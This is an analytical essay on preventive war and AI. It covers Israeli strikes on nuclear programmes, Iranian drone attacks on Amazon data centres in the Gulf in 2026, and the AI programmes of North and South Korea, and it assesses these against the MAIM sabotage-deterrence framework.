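Israel has nuclear weapons and Iran does not, so Iran relied for deterrence on missiles, drones, allied militias and the threat to Gulf shipping. These failed to prevent attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. They may still limit what its enemies do next, since Trump had not decided by December whether to resume major combat. For Israel, attacking a nuclear programme is safer before it produces a bomb, because a later attack could bring nuclear retaliation.

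Israel applied this reasoning to other countries first. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin then declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy that became known as the Begin doctrine. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building secretly in its eastern desert. Neither raid led to a war, and Israel did not admit the 2007 raid until 2018.

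After the raids, Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, which ended only after its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. Historians disagree about how far the Osirak raid caused that effort, but it clearly did not end Iraq's interest in a bomb.

Iran was a harder target because it spread its nuclear facilities over many sites and put some of them underground. Sabotage and theft came before the bombing of 2025. The Stuxnet worm of the 2000s is "believed to be an Israeli and American creation", according to an Associated Press report quoted in Law in Action's *Israel’s Killing Machine and the Enemies Within*. In 2018 Israel stole tens of thousands of pages of Iranian nuclear records. The White House still says that the 2025 bombing "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Yet Swan and colleagues report that by December 2026 Prime Minister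 Benjamin Netanyahu was lobbying Washington for another campaign, with strikes on suspected nuclear and chemical weapons sites. He had lost his majority in October, and his opponents note that a new war could delay his departure. But Trump told an interviewer that Israeli strikes would "make sense" even under a new government.

A simple inequality helps to explain why prevention keeps returning. Suppose that *p* is the chance that the enemy gets the weapon if left alone, *r* is the fraction of that chance that a strike removes, *H* is the harm the weapon would do, and *C* is the cost of the strike. The strike looks worthwhile if

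*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

An Israeli government that sees an Iranian bomb as a threat to the country's survival will give *H* an enormous value. Even a strike that removes a small part of the danger then seems worthwhile, and so does another strike after Iran rebuilds. The inequality doesn't account for the possibility that a strike makes the enemy want the weapon more, as may have happened in Iraq. Iran International has reported growing calls in Iran to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

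The record is discouraging for MAIM. Proponents expect the threat of sabotage to restrain a state, but Iran continued its nuclear work through years of actual sabotage. An attack on China would also carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that the attacks on Iran did not.

### Does the habit extend to AI?

There is little sign so far that Israel attacks Iran to hold back its AI. Officials' stated war aims concern nuclear and chemical weapons, missiles and Iran's navy. The categories the White House published cover fewer than 5,000 of its 13,000 targets, so the rest could include AI sites. Even a strike on an AI site would be hard to interpret. Sharif University is under foreign sanctions for work on missiles and other military projects, which would give Israel a motive to attack it regardless of the AI platform. An Israeli strike in March killed Alireza Tangsiri, who had made most of the claims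 about AI-guided missiles, but he also commanded the naval force that threatened the strait.

The inequality may explain why AI has not become a target in its own right. Iran is very unlikely to build a frontier model. A smarter drone would do far less harm than a nuclear bomb, and bombing would do little to stop Iran from building one, because the software is easy to copy and the Nvidia module found in Ukraine is a commercial product. Export controls already keep most advanced chips out of Iran and cost much less than a war. A system that could reliably disable Israel's air defences or power grid might become a target, especially if it ran at one known site. The clearest attacks on computing infrastructure in this war were by Iran, on commercial data centres in the Gulf.

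AI affects preventive war more as a tool for attacking than as a target of attack. If software can find hidden facilities and plan hundreds of strikes quickly, leaders may expect an attack on a nuclear site to remove more of the danger with fewer losses, and so consider it worthwhile sooner. But the 2026 war was expensive in ways that had little to do with finding targets, such as the loss of shipping through Hormuz.

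A military campaign unrelated to AI could also set back Iran's AI projects. Netanyahu's plans in December included destroying Iran's energy infrastructure, which could cut off the electricity that processor farms need.

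## Attacks on data centres in the Iran war of 2026

In the 2026 war, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and Israeli or American forces apparently hit two computing sites in Tehran. Physical strikes on data centres are one of the later steps in MAIM's ladder, and the world had very little experience of them before this war. These attacks are therefore useful evidence, even though superintelligence was not at stake.

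### Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain

On 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A strike nearby damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on the public cloud, meaning data centres whose computing power any business can rent.

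The time of the attack is uncertain. RUSI puts it before sunrise, but AWS said in its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, that "objects" had struck a site at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the Emirates. AWS named drones as the cause only about 36 hours after it first reported a disruption, according to The Stack.

The strikes damaged buildings and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. Banks, payment services and delivery apps had outages. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centres, so that a service spread over several zones can survive the loss of one. This works well against an ordinary fire or power cut, but in a country as small as Bahrain every zone is within reach of the same drones. AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the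 UAE and Bahrain*, 2026) and advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. The Financial Times reported a drone strike on an Amazon site there on 1 April, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July, this time with missiles. He dates the first attack in Bahrain to 30 April, which conflicts with AWS's account of damage in March.

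On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still repairing the other two zones and promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had moved before the Bahrain region failed, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

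RUSI thinks it "highly likely" that Iran meant to hit the Emirati sites. Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely, and a data centre is a large building. Afterwards the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included AWS, Google and Microsoft.

The evidence of intent is weaker for the first damage in Bahrain. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that another Iranian agency, Fars, said Iran had attacked that site to identify its role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". But AWS said the drone did not hit the site directly, so Iran may have been claiming credit for an accident. There is much less doubt that the July attack was deliberate, since Iran announced it and said it had struck the site again because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence.

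The researcher writing for NDTV suggests that the data centres may have been targets of opportunity, since they are big, fragile and have no air defences. The data centres were a small part of Iran's campaign. Mohammed Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) reports that about 400 of some 7,400 Iranian missiles and drones had got through by 6 May. NDTV counts four that struck data centres, or roughly 1% of those that got through. Even if Iran chose the data centres because they were easy to hit, the strikes were still deliberate.

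### Why attack a commercial data centre?

RUSI suggests three motives, which could all have applied at once. One is to impose economic costs. The Gulf states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and drone strikes damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. Hitting any foreign company's data centre, including a Chinese one, could have frightened investors, but hitting an American company's could also hurt the US stock market, which American technology companies drive.

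A second motive is to disrupt military computing, or to find out which services the enemy's forces were using by observing the effects of a strike. AWS and Google have long-term contracts with Israel's armed forces, and they share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Microsoft and Oracle. The third motive is to disrupt everyday life so that ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

Iran's official explanation for the strikes is military, but it has the least evidence behind it. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used these sites. Researchers at Just Security, quoted by NDTV, pointed out that the United States requires cloud companies to keep its military data on American territory or on military bases unless it gives special permission. They knew of no such permission for the Gulf. Kahn reports that nobody outside has established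 whether the strikes affected American military work. The disruption to banks and the alarm among investors, however, are well documented.

Iran also had a legal reason to describe the sites as military. The law of war protects civilian property, including data centres that serve only civilians, but allows attacks on data centres that a military owns and operates. An attacker may sometimes strike a site that serves both military and civilian customers, but only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians.

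This test is hard to apply to the cloud. Providers do not publish lists of their customers or say where each one's data is stored. They can also move work between sites with little interruption, so even a correct assessment could be out of date by the time the drones arrived. "They don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'", Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told Goldman. RUSI adds that even if the sites had held American or Israeli military work, its value would not necessarily have justified the harm to civilians. If Iran did not know what was running there, it had no sound way to weigh one against the other.

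### The strikes in Tehran

On 11 March a missile struck a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. NDTV cites a Jerusalem Post report that American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. Goldman writes that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's attacks, but he does not name the site. A state bank's computers would be a natural target for anyone trying to disrupt the government's payments, so the strike may have had nothing to do with AI.

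The strike on Sharif University of Technology had a clearer connection to AI. According to Anews, Fars said the strike hit the university's data centre on the evening of 5 April, and that the site supported Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. Hearst, in *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, dates the blast to 6 April and reports damage to several buildings, including those of an AI centre. The university's president said the centre held important databases and its staff had spent two years training AI models in Persian. A student who worked there said the strike had destroyed most of the equipment. Other early Iranian accounts, reposted in Pan-African News Wire's *US-Israeli Attack Targets Iran's Sharif University of Technology, Causing Damage* (2026), mention the university's mosque, a gas installation and a building of its "scientific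 and cultural center". The president promised to rebuild, but it is unclear how much of the platform survived.

Iran's first vice-president accused the United States of dropping a bunker-buster bomb on the campus. Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) cites reports, based on Israeli officials, that the attack targeted facilities linked to military research. According to the article, AI computing used in defence research may have been the target, but Israel had not released detailed evidence. The student told Hearst that the centre had no military connection. He may not have known about all its work, but he was better placed to know than most commentators.

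Israel had been much more open about striking another university in Tehran. In March its military said it had hit wind tunnels and a chemistry centre at Imam Hossein University, which belongs to the Revolutionary Guard, according to i24NEWS's *IDF targets military sites in IRGC-affiliated university in Tehran strikes*. Iran's science ministry counts at least 30 universities attacked in the war, and the British Society for Middle Eastern Studies counts at least 16 universities and research centres damaged. Their laboratories worked on subjects as varied as lasers and vaccines. The AI centre may therefore have been hit as one research site among many, especially since Sharif was under sanctions for missile work. The strike set back Iranian AI, but there is too little evidence to say that this was its purpose.

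### From lists of companies to a threat in November

Iran's threats against American technology companies became more specific during the spring. Tasnim's list appeared about ten days after the first strikes, and according to Goldman, the Revolutionary Guard named 29 sites in the region. On 31 March, Iranian state media listed companies Iran would target, including Apple, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir. Two days later, state media said Iran had attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which NDTV reports only as an Iranian claim.

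In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion group of data centres that OpenAI and other American companies are building with G42, an Emirati AI company. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra air base, which hosts American troops, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

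The broadest threat came from Rezaei, Iran's security chief, in a CNN interview published on 29 November. He said that Iran could attack American-linked data centres in the region if President Trump resumed military action, and that this would cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He did not name any sites or say that Iran had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. It was also unclear what would count as resuming military action, because limited American strikes had continued through the autumn.

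The prediction about the American economy is not credible. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that about six analysts consulted by CNN expected that a sustained campaign would badly hurt the Gulf economies but not the American one. The Gulf states have about 115 data centres. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that the United States is likely to have around half of the global data-centre market by 2030. The threat to the Gulf is more credible because Iran has already carried out such attacks.

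### Did the strikes slow AI building in the Gulf?

Soliman argued in May that the strikes had failed. He thinks Iran wanted to make investors doubt that the Gulf was stable enough for AI, but that the region still had cheap energy, government funds willing to wait decades for a return, and a good position for serving customers in South Asia and East Africa. The investment firm Brookfield had confirmed that a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. Gulf officials told Soliman that they would not slow down, though they had reason to say so whatever their plans. He acknowledged that some American companies were waiting to see how the war ended.

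Later evidence makes "failed" look too strong. In June, DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) reported that the blockades of the Strait of Hormuz had delayed deliveries of hardware, though this delay came from the wider war rather than the strikes on data centres. The strikes affected insurance more directly. By August, premiums for data centres were rising fast and some insurers would not take on certain risks, according to Goldman.

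The largest known effect is on the Emirates' planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, whose first phase is Stargate UAE. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the government was revising them because of the war. It will probably spread most of the data centres around the country and may put some underground. It is also adding air defences to the design. The first phase will go ahead with some changes. Reuters could not establish whether the revisions would delay the project or raise its cost. G42 says work is progressing as planned, but the investigative group Bellingcat has found signs that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the damage from Iranian strikes.

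Building underground would be expensive. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas, said that an underground data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). He estimates that it takes over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three on the surface. Hall has a commercial interest in the subject, but even a much smaller difference would matter on a campus of this size.

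Soliman is more optimistic about air defence, because Gulf defences stopped about 95% of Iranian drones. That rate may not be enough to protect a single valuable site. If each drone independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance of at least one hit, and one who sends 60 has a 95% chance. One hit might not disable a large campus, but it could destroy the cooling equipment outside a building and force that building to shut down. Defence would also be a continuing expense. In June 2025, before the war, the former American official Matt Pottinger proposed that companies building AI data centres in the Gulf contribute $3 billion a year to their defence, according to Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025).

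Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* presents the redesign as a victory for Iran, although the Emirates are still building the project. Soliman, by contrast, had recommended dispersed sites and stronger buildings, and he expected the danger to make the Gulf build more carefully. He seems to be right that the strikes did not end the Gulf's plans, but they have probably made those plans more expensive.

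### How the episode compares with MAIM

The table sets the main requirements and assumptions of MAIM beside Iran's attacks on Amazon and the strike on Sharif University.

| MAIM requires or assumes | Attacks on Amazon | Strike on Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is seeking superintelligence | No, the sites ran ordinary cloud services | No, the centre trained Persian models and served universities |
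| The attacker can see what the project is doing | Iran could find the buildings but probably did not know what ran in them | Unknown |
| A warning comes first | Iran named the companies only after the first strikes | No known warning about AI |
| Sabotage sets the project back | Permanent loss of some data, though most customers moved | Most equipment destroyed, by one student's account |
| Each side has AI that the other can damage | The United States had far more to lose than Iran | Iran could not easily reach AI laboratories in the United States |
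| The project is on its owner's territory | No, the sites were in the UAE and Bahrain | Yes |
| Sabotage happens short of war | No, the war had begun | No, the war had begun |

The attacks support MAIM most strongly on the physical vulnerability of data centres, since Iran disabled an entire AWS region with a small part of its arsenal. But it did so during a war, when Gulf air defences also faced thousands of other missiles and drones. A state that wanted to stop a single AI project in peacetime would have to start the fighting itself. The Emirati redesign also shows how a threatened state can adapt. If the new campus is dispersed and partly underground, it will be harder to sabotage than the original.

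AWS's customers avoided most of the damage by moving their work elsewhere, which seems to support MIRI's objection that developers can go back to a saved copy. The comparison is limited, though, because a bank's software can run on a small share of another data centre, while a frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips. A developer with a copy abroad would keep its model but might wait months for enough computing power to continue training. A developer with all its copies in the same region could also lose the model, as some AWS customers lost their data.

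Iran's difficulty in learning what the data centres were used for is a bad sign for MAIM. Iran found the site of Stargate UAE before its location was public, so a large AI campus is evidently hard to hide from a regional power. But MAIM requires a state to know whether the computers inside are automating AI research or handling bank payments, and Iran apparently did not even know whether Amazon's sites had military customers.

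The war provides little evidence about deterrence itself. Iran attacked in retaliation and did not ask anyone to abandon an AI project, so abandoning one would not have satisfied it. Rezaei's November warning was a deterrent threat, but he threatened the data centres to prevent a war rather than to stop an AI project. Trump had said earlier that month that he was "highly unlikely" to need to return to war, so any restraint that followed would be weak evidence that the threat worked. The strikes in March did not stop the American and Israeli campaign.

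MAIM also depends on each side having an AI project that it is afraid to lose. Iran had little to lose, and the damage at Sharif did not stop it from attacking Amazon again in July. Iran was already enduring thousands of strikes on its armed forces and industry, so losing an AI centre could hardly have changed its decisions. An enemy's data centres are attractive targets for a state in that position because the enemy cannot inflict a comparable loss in return.

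The governments whose territory Iran struck hosted American forces but could not have ended the war. The Emirates had also agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for American chips, which tied their AI industry to the United States. When an American company builds data centres abroad, an enemy can damage its computers without striking American territory. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, does not explain what would follow if a rival struck the Abu Dhabi campus to stop a frontier project there. The Emirates would suffer the damage, and Washington would have to decide whether to treat it as an attack on the United States.

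## North and South Korea: AI under sanctions and under an alliance

Like the Emirates, South Korea is building very large data centres within range of a hostile neighbour's missiles. On 28 November 2026 President Lee Jae Myung launched construction of a 2.4-gigawatt site at Donghae, a port in the province that borders North Korea. The total cost, including computing equipment, could reach about $90 billion, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *В Южной Корее построят гигантский ИИ-комплекс за 90 миллиардов долларов*. Unlike India or Iran, South Korea is also paying for a programme to train frontier models. North Korea cannot openly buy advanced chips and mostly uses AI that foreigners have built. But it has nuclear weapons, while South Korea has none and relies on an American promise of nuclear protection.

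### North Korea's borrowed AI

Outsiders know North Korea's AI work mainly from scientific papers, state media and the online activity of its hackers. The country set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, according to Lincoln Daily News' *North Korea's AI development raises concerns, report says*. Its scientists have since published on Covid-19, nuclear reactor safety, war-gaming and surveillance, as The Star's *North Korea's AI development raises concerns* (2024) reported. From 2017 to 2023 North Korea produced only 161 papers that may have involved AI, ranking 145th in the world, while China produced about 860,000. Secret military research would not appear in these figures.

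Foreign scholars helped with some of this research. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found co-authors at 45 universities and institutes, most often in China. A UN Security Council resolution forbids scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea, and some of the Chinese universities are on an American trade blacklist for their links to China's military. But the analyst behind the study saw "no indication" that the joint work had led directly to military uses, according to *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*.

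The military claims come mostly from state media. In May 2026 North Korea announced its first missile tests with AI guidance, which no outsider has verified, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Weapons Era Begins in North Korea*. In October Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, visited a drone exhibition and called for "absolute superiority" in drone warfare. Film of the tests showed small exploding drones destroying mock-ups of South Korean guard posts. Some of the drones seemed to receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, as drones do in Ukraine, according to Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian*. Those drones may not have needed AI, because a cable resists jamming and lets a human keep steering.

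There is better evidence of AI use by North Koreans who take remote computing jobs at foreign companies under false identities. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes how a worker uses a language model to write a CV for a particular job, then copies the live subtitles from the interview into the model and reads out its answers. Since the third quarter of 2025, more workers have also altered their faces and voices. One worker interviewed with an AI company through a recruiter in Florida, and on the same day about 20 other companies showed interest in hiring him for AI jobs. That example comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, so other researchers cannot check it.

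The workers' wages help fund the state, including its weapons, and some workers also steal their employers' technology. North Korean hackers use AI to write convincing emails and to create and debug malicious code. They have apparently found more uses for it since January 2024, when South Korea's intelligence service had seen them use it only to look for targets and hacking techniques. They were already successful without AI, and as with Iran's hackers, it has mainly let them do familiar work faster and on a larger scale.

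### What sanctions prevent

Sanctions restrict training AI models much more than using them. In *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, the analyst Hyuk Kim (2024) suggests that they may have blocked hardware purchases while research continued. The thousands of advanced chips needed to train a frontier model are hard to smuggle. A worker who consults a commercial chatbot during a job interview needs only a laptop and an internet connection, because the chips are in somebody else's data centre. The company that runs the chatbot can close his account, but it can't stop him from using an open-weight model he has already downloaded. Smaller open-weight models run on ordinary computers.

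North Korea can still try to smuggle chips or import them through China and Russia. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* reports that a 2024 treaty with Russia promises cooperation on AI, among other technologies. Jobs at foreign AI companies provide training as well as money. 38 North cites reports of a new military intelligence unit, Research Center 227, close to the universities that train the country's hackers. The unit appears to bring together skills that workers have learned abroad.

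Enforcement has also become harder to track. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Eleven countries, including the United States and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team, but it lacks the UN's authority.

### South Korea's frontier programme

In June 2025 South Korea started a competition to build national foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies and public bodies can adapt. The government chose five teams and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The teams had to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped two of them. One was Naver Cloud, an early favourite that had adapted foreign models, according to *LG, SKT, Upstage advance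 in Korea's sovereign AI project* (The Korea Herald).

The start-up Motif later joined the competition, but the ministry eliminated it in August. Its model ranked tenth in the world on a performance index by Artificial Analysis, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and officials thought the model less useful in practice than its rivals, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The ministry expects to choose two finalists from the three remaining teams in February 2027.

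By then the government had begun to doubt that the original target could be met. It now plans a separate frontier AI programme, starting in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and the rest will pay for training data. Participating companies must match the government's investment. The government's share alone is about three times the budget of India's national AI programme.

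A Korean laboratory with 10,000 processors could supply, in less than 12 days, the computing time that DeepSeek reported for its 2024 model. But that model is now old, and the programme's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, not with the best American ones. "Today's frontier and next year's frontier are different," Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Another professor asked why anyone would use the national foundation models if the frontier programme produced something better.

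Nearly all of this depends on Nvidia. The government is buying about 35,000 processors directly, of which 21,000 had arrived by mid-November and the rest were due in early 2027, according to Soha's *Nvidia giữ cam kết cung cấp 260.000 GPU cho Hàn Quốc*. The 35,000 are part of a plan announced in 2025 for Nvidia to supply up to 260,000 to the government and to companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, people in South Korea were worried enough that the science minister announced the next day that the company would keep its promise (The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026)).

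South Korea has more bargaining power than most of Nvidia's customers, because Samsung and SK hynix are among the few makers of the fast memory that AI processors need. The country also has companies that design AI chips. One of them, Rebellions, agreed in November to connect its processors to Nvidia's in data centres run by SK Telecom, according to Report's *Nvidia, SKT и Rebellions создадут гетерогенную вычислительную систему для ИИ* (2026). The deal gives Korean chips a larger market, but they supplement Nvidia's system rather than replace it.

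### Military AI in the South

The South Korean army already has some AI in its command software. An upgraded system received in January 2026 gives commanders AI-analysed data and lets them share information with unmanned equipment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Army deploys new command information system after upgrade* (2026). The army also has a generative AI for office work, Arvis, which it says cuts a set of weekly tasks from 700 minutes to 21. When asked at a demonstration where Kim Jong Un was, Arvis answered that it had no access to such information (UA.News' *South Korean army unveils Arvis AI system*).

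South Korea's more ambitious systems are still at the research stage. In October 2026 the defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI centres, where researchers will train robots to clear mines and scout for chemical hazards. Other centres will work on command and control and on automatic target recognition for the air force, according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (2026). The army has commissioned a study of a platform that would search satellite images for changes, help identify targets and assess the damage after a strike. In The Korea Herald's *South Korean military eyes AI-powered platform to integrate satellite, geospatial data*, a military official said that "significant challenges" remained, including security and compatibility with existing systems.

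The ministry wants "sovereign AI" for its forces, including a model built for defence. Naver Cloud, which lost its place in the national competition because it relied on foreign models, is among the companies seeking this work. In September it showed officers software that detects signs of artillery fire in a simulated battle and alerts the commander. The company insisted that the military must make the final decision.

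### What the alliance provides

Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, argues that the North's long-range missiles are meant to weaken the American promise to defend South Korea. If they can reach American cities, a US president might hesitate to defend Seoul. Han wants Seoul and Washington to share control over nuclear weapons more closely. He estimates North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can make enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. Kristensen and Korda's estimate is at the lower end of his range.

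AI cannot replace the American guarantee, but doubts about the guarantee make some kinds of AI more attractive to Seoul. A government unsure of its ally's nuclear response has more reason to want conventional weapons that can destroy missiles before launch, and those weapons are of little use without a way to find the missiles quickly.

The alliance also limits what South Korea can do alone. In a war, most of its forces would come under a combined command led by an American general with a South Korean deputy. Targeting software would therefore have to work with American systems, and American officers would probably have a say in when to use it. Washington has even more influence over the frontier programme, which it could stop by blocking the export of Nvidia's processors, without the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

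### Early strikes and the fear of them

South Korea's Kill Chain plan is to strike North Korean missiles, and possibly the leadership, if it detects an imminent attack. It is part of a wider strategy that also includes missile defence and massive retaliation. In 2022 Kim Jong Un cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*.

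North Korea passed a new nuclear law that September. Its 2013 law had presented nuclear weapons as a response to attack by a nuclear state. According to NK News' *Full text*, the new law allows their use if North Korea thinks an attack is imminent, even a non-nuclear one. If an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a preset plan. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this clause as a way to deter a decapitation strike (an attack meant to kill the leadership), which South Korea and the United States had simulated in joint exercises.

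"Automatically" could mean that an official chosen by Kim Jong Un would give the order to launch the missiles, as analysts suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. There is no public evidence that an AI system has that authority.

North Korea's parliament passed a revised constitution in March, and the government published it in November, as Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*. Article 89 allows Kim Jong Un to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the command that runs them. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), this very probably puts an existing arrangement in writing. The provision falls short of the automatic strike that some press reports in 2026 claimed was now in the constitution.

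The revision came about three weeks after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. "Iran was the wake-up call," the historian Andrei Lankov said in Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response*. If 38 North is right, though, events in Iran may explain why North Korea publicised the arrangement but not why it exists. The 2022 law shows that North Korea already feared a strike on its leadership.

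Lankov thinks that the North's leaders now fear satellite tracking most. Israel reportedly followed Iranian leaders through hacked traffic cameras, but Pyongyang has few cameras and a closed computer network, so AI would have little such data to analyse. But the North cannot prevent other countries from taking satellite images, which are the kind of data the South Korean army's study concerns. Even a system that worked badly could alarm Pyongyang, just as an inaccurate Indian system for finding missile launchers could alarm Pakistan.

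Faster detection could also make South Korea and the United States less hasty. A government that expects to see an attack only at the last moment has to treat early signs as serious, while one that can watch a launcher continuously can wait for better evidence. An invented example shows how much time this might save. Suppose that a North Korean crew needs 30 minutes to prepare a missile, that South Korea needs 10 minutes to find it, and that a South Korean missile takes 5 minutes to reach it. Leaders in Seoul have

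30 − 10 − 5 = 15 minutes

to decide whether they are watching an attack or an exercise. If AI cuts the search to 2 minutes, they have 23 minutes. But North Korea could respond with missiles that take only 15 minutes to prepare. The South's leaders would then have 8 minutes, fewer than before they had AI.

The extra minutes are useful only if they help leaders judge what the North intends. According to Han, North Korea regularly rehearses nuclear strikes on South Korean ports, airbases and command posts, and a realistic rehearsal may look much like preparation for war. South Korea already distinguishes tests from attacks. In May 2026 its military detected several launches, including a ballistic missile that flew about 80 kilometres out to sea, and did not strike back. This only weakly supports the optimistic view, because Seoul is used to such tests and might behave differently in a crisis.

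The optimistic view also leaves out how the North would react. Better warning probably makes a mistaken South Korean strike less likely, but the satellites and software that provide it could also guide a deliberate strike on Kim Jong Un, and Seoul has no easy way to prove that it would use them only for defence. Kim might delegate launch authority earlier in a crisis to protect his ability to retaliate. More people could then start a nuclear war by mistake, perhaps because they took a failed communications link for an attack on the leadership.

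Politics could reduce the danger more than software could. President Lee has rejected unification by force and in August called for talks on a peace settlement to replace the armistice. North Korea, however, has removed reunification from its constitution, although the new text reportedly avoids openly hostile language (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

### Does either programme answer the other?

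North Korea's AI effort is a poor explanation for South Korea's national models, although The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* presents the South's AI effort partly as a response to the North's. The government measures the models against American and Chinese ones, and LG, one of the three remaining competitors, wants its model for power generation, chemicals and biotechnology. South Korea would want to sell its own AI even if North Korea gave up the technology. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon did mention cyber threats when he defended the frontier programme, and North Korean hackers are an obvious source of them, but the programme followed the release of Claude Mythos, an American model.

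South Korea's military AI has more to do with North Korea. The defence ministry wants robots mainly because the country has fewer young men to conscript, but it needs a large army because of North Korea. Even so, its planned systems would mostly look for artillery, missiles and troops, which South Korea would want to find even if North Korea had no AI.

North Korea's motives are harder to establish because its government publishes claims and slogans instead of budgets. Its uses of AI suggest that money and regime survival come first. Fake remote work brings in foreign currency, surveillance helps control the population, and cheap drones could help it fight a richer enemy. The mock South Korean guard posts show that the drones are meant for use against South Korea. But North Korea learned how to use drones largely from the war in Ukraine, where its soldiers fought for Russia, rather than from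 South Korean laboratories.

North and South Korea respond to each other much more clearly in their plans for a first strike than in their AI programmes. North Korea wrote its nuclear law with South Korea's Kill Chain plan in mind, and its growing arsenal gives South Korea more reason to want early warning and fast strikes. AI could speed up these responses, even though neither country started its AI programme because of the other's.

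## What outside powers supply to regional militaries

Both Koreas depend on foreign AI technology, and militaries in the other rivalries also rely on outsiders for some of their AI. A great power could try to restrain a regional war by threatening to withdraw what it supplies, but some parts of a military AI system are much easier to withdraw than others.

### What a supplier can take back

A complete transfer of military AI can include a weapon, its software, training data, a cloud service, updates, live intelligence and trained people.

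A supplier is unlikely to get back a weapon it has delivered, but it can still refuse to send spare parts or replacements. This matters most for weapons an army uses up quickly. An exploding drone flies only once, so an army that launches hundreds a day soon needs more.

A client can keep using software installed on its own computers, as it can an open-weight model, unless the software's licence expires or the supplier has hidden a way to disable it. The client can also easily copy training data, such as labelled pictures of tanks or recordings of enemy radars. Even if it returned the data, it could keep the models it had trained.

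Software and data lose value as the enemy changes. If the enemy buys a new radar or better decoys, a model trained on old examples will make more mistakes. A supplier that stops sending updates can therefore weaken a system over months, unless the client knows how to retrain the model.

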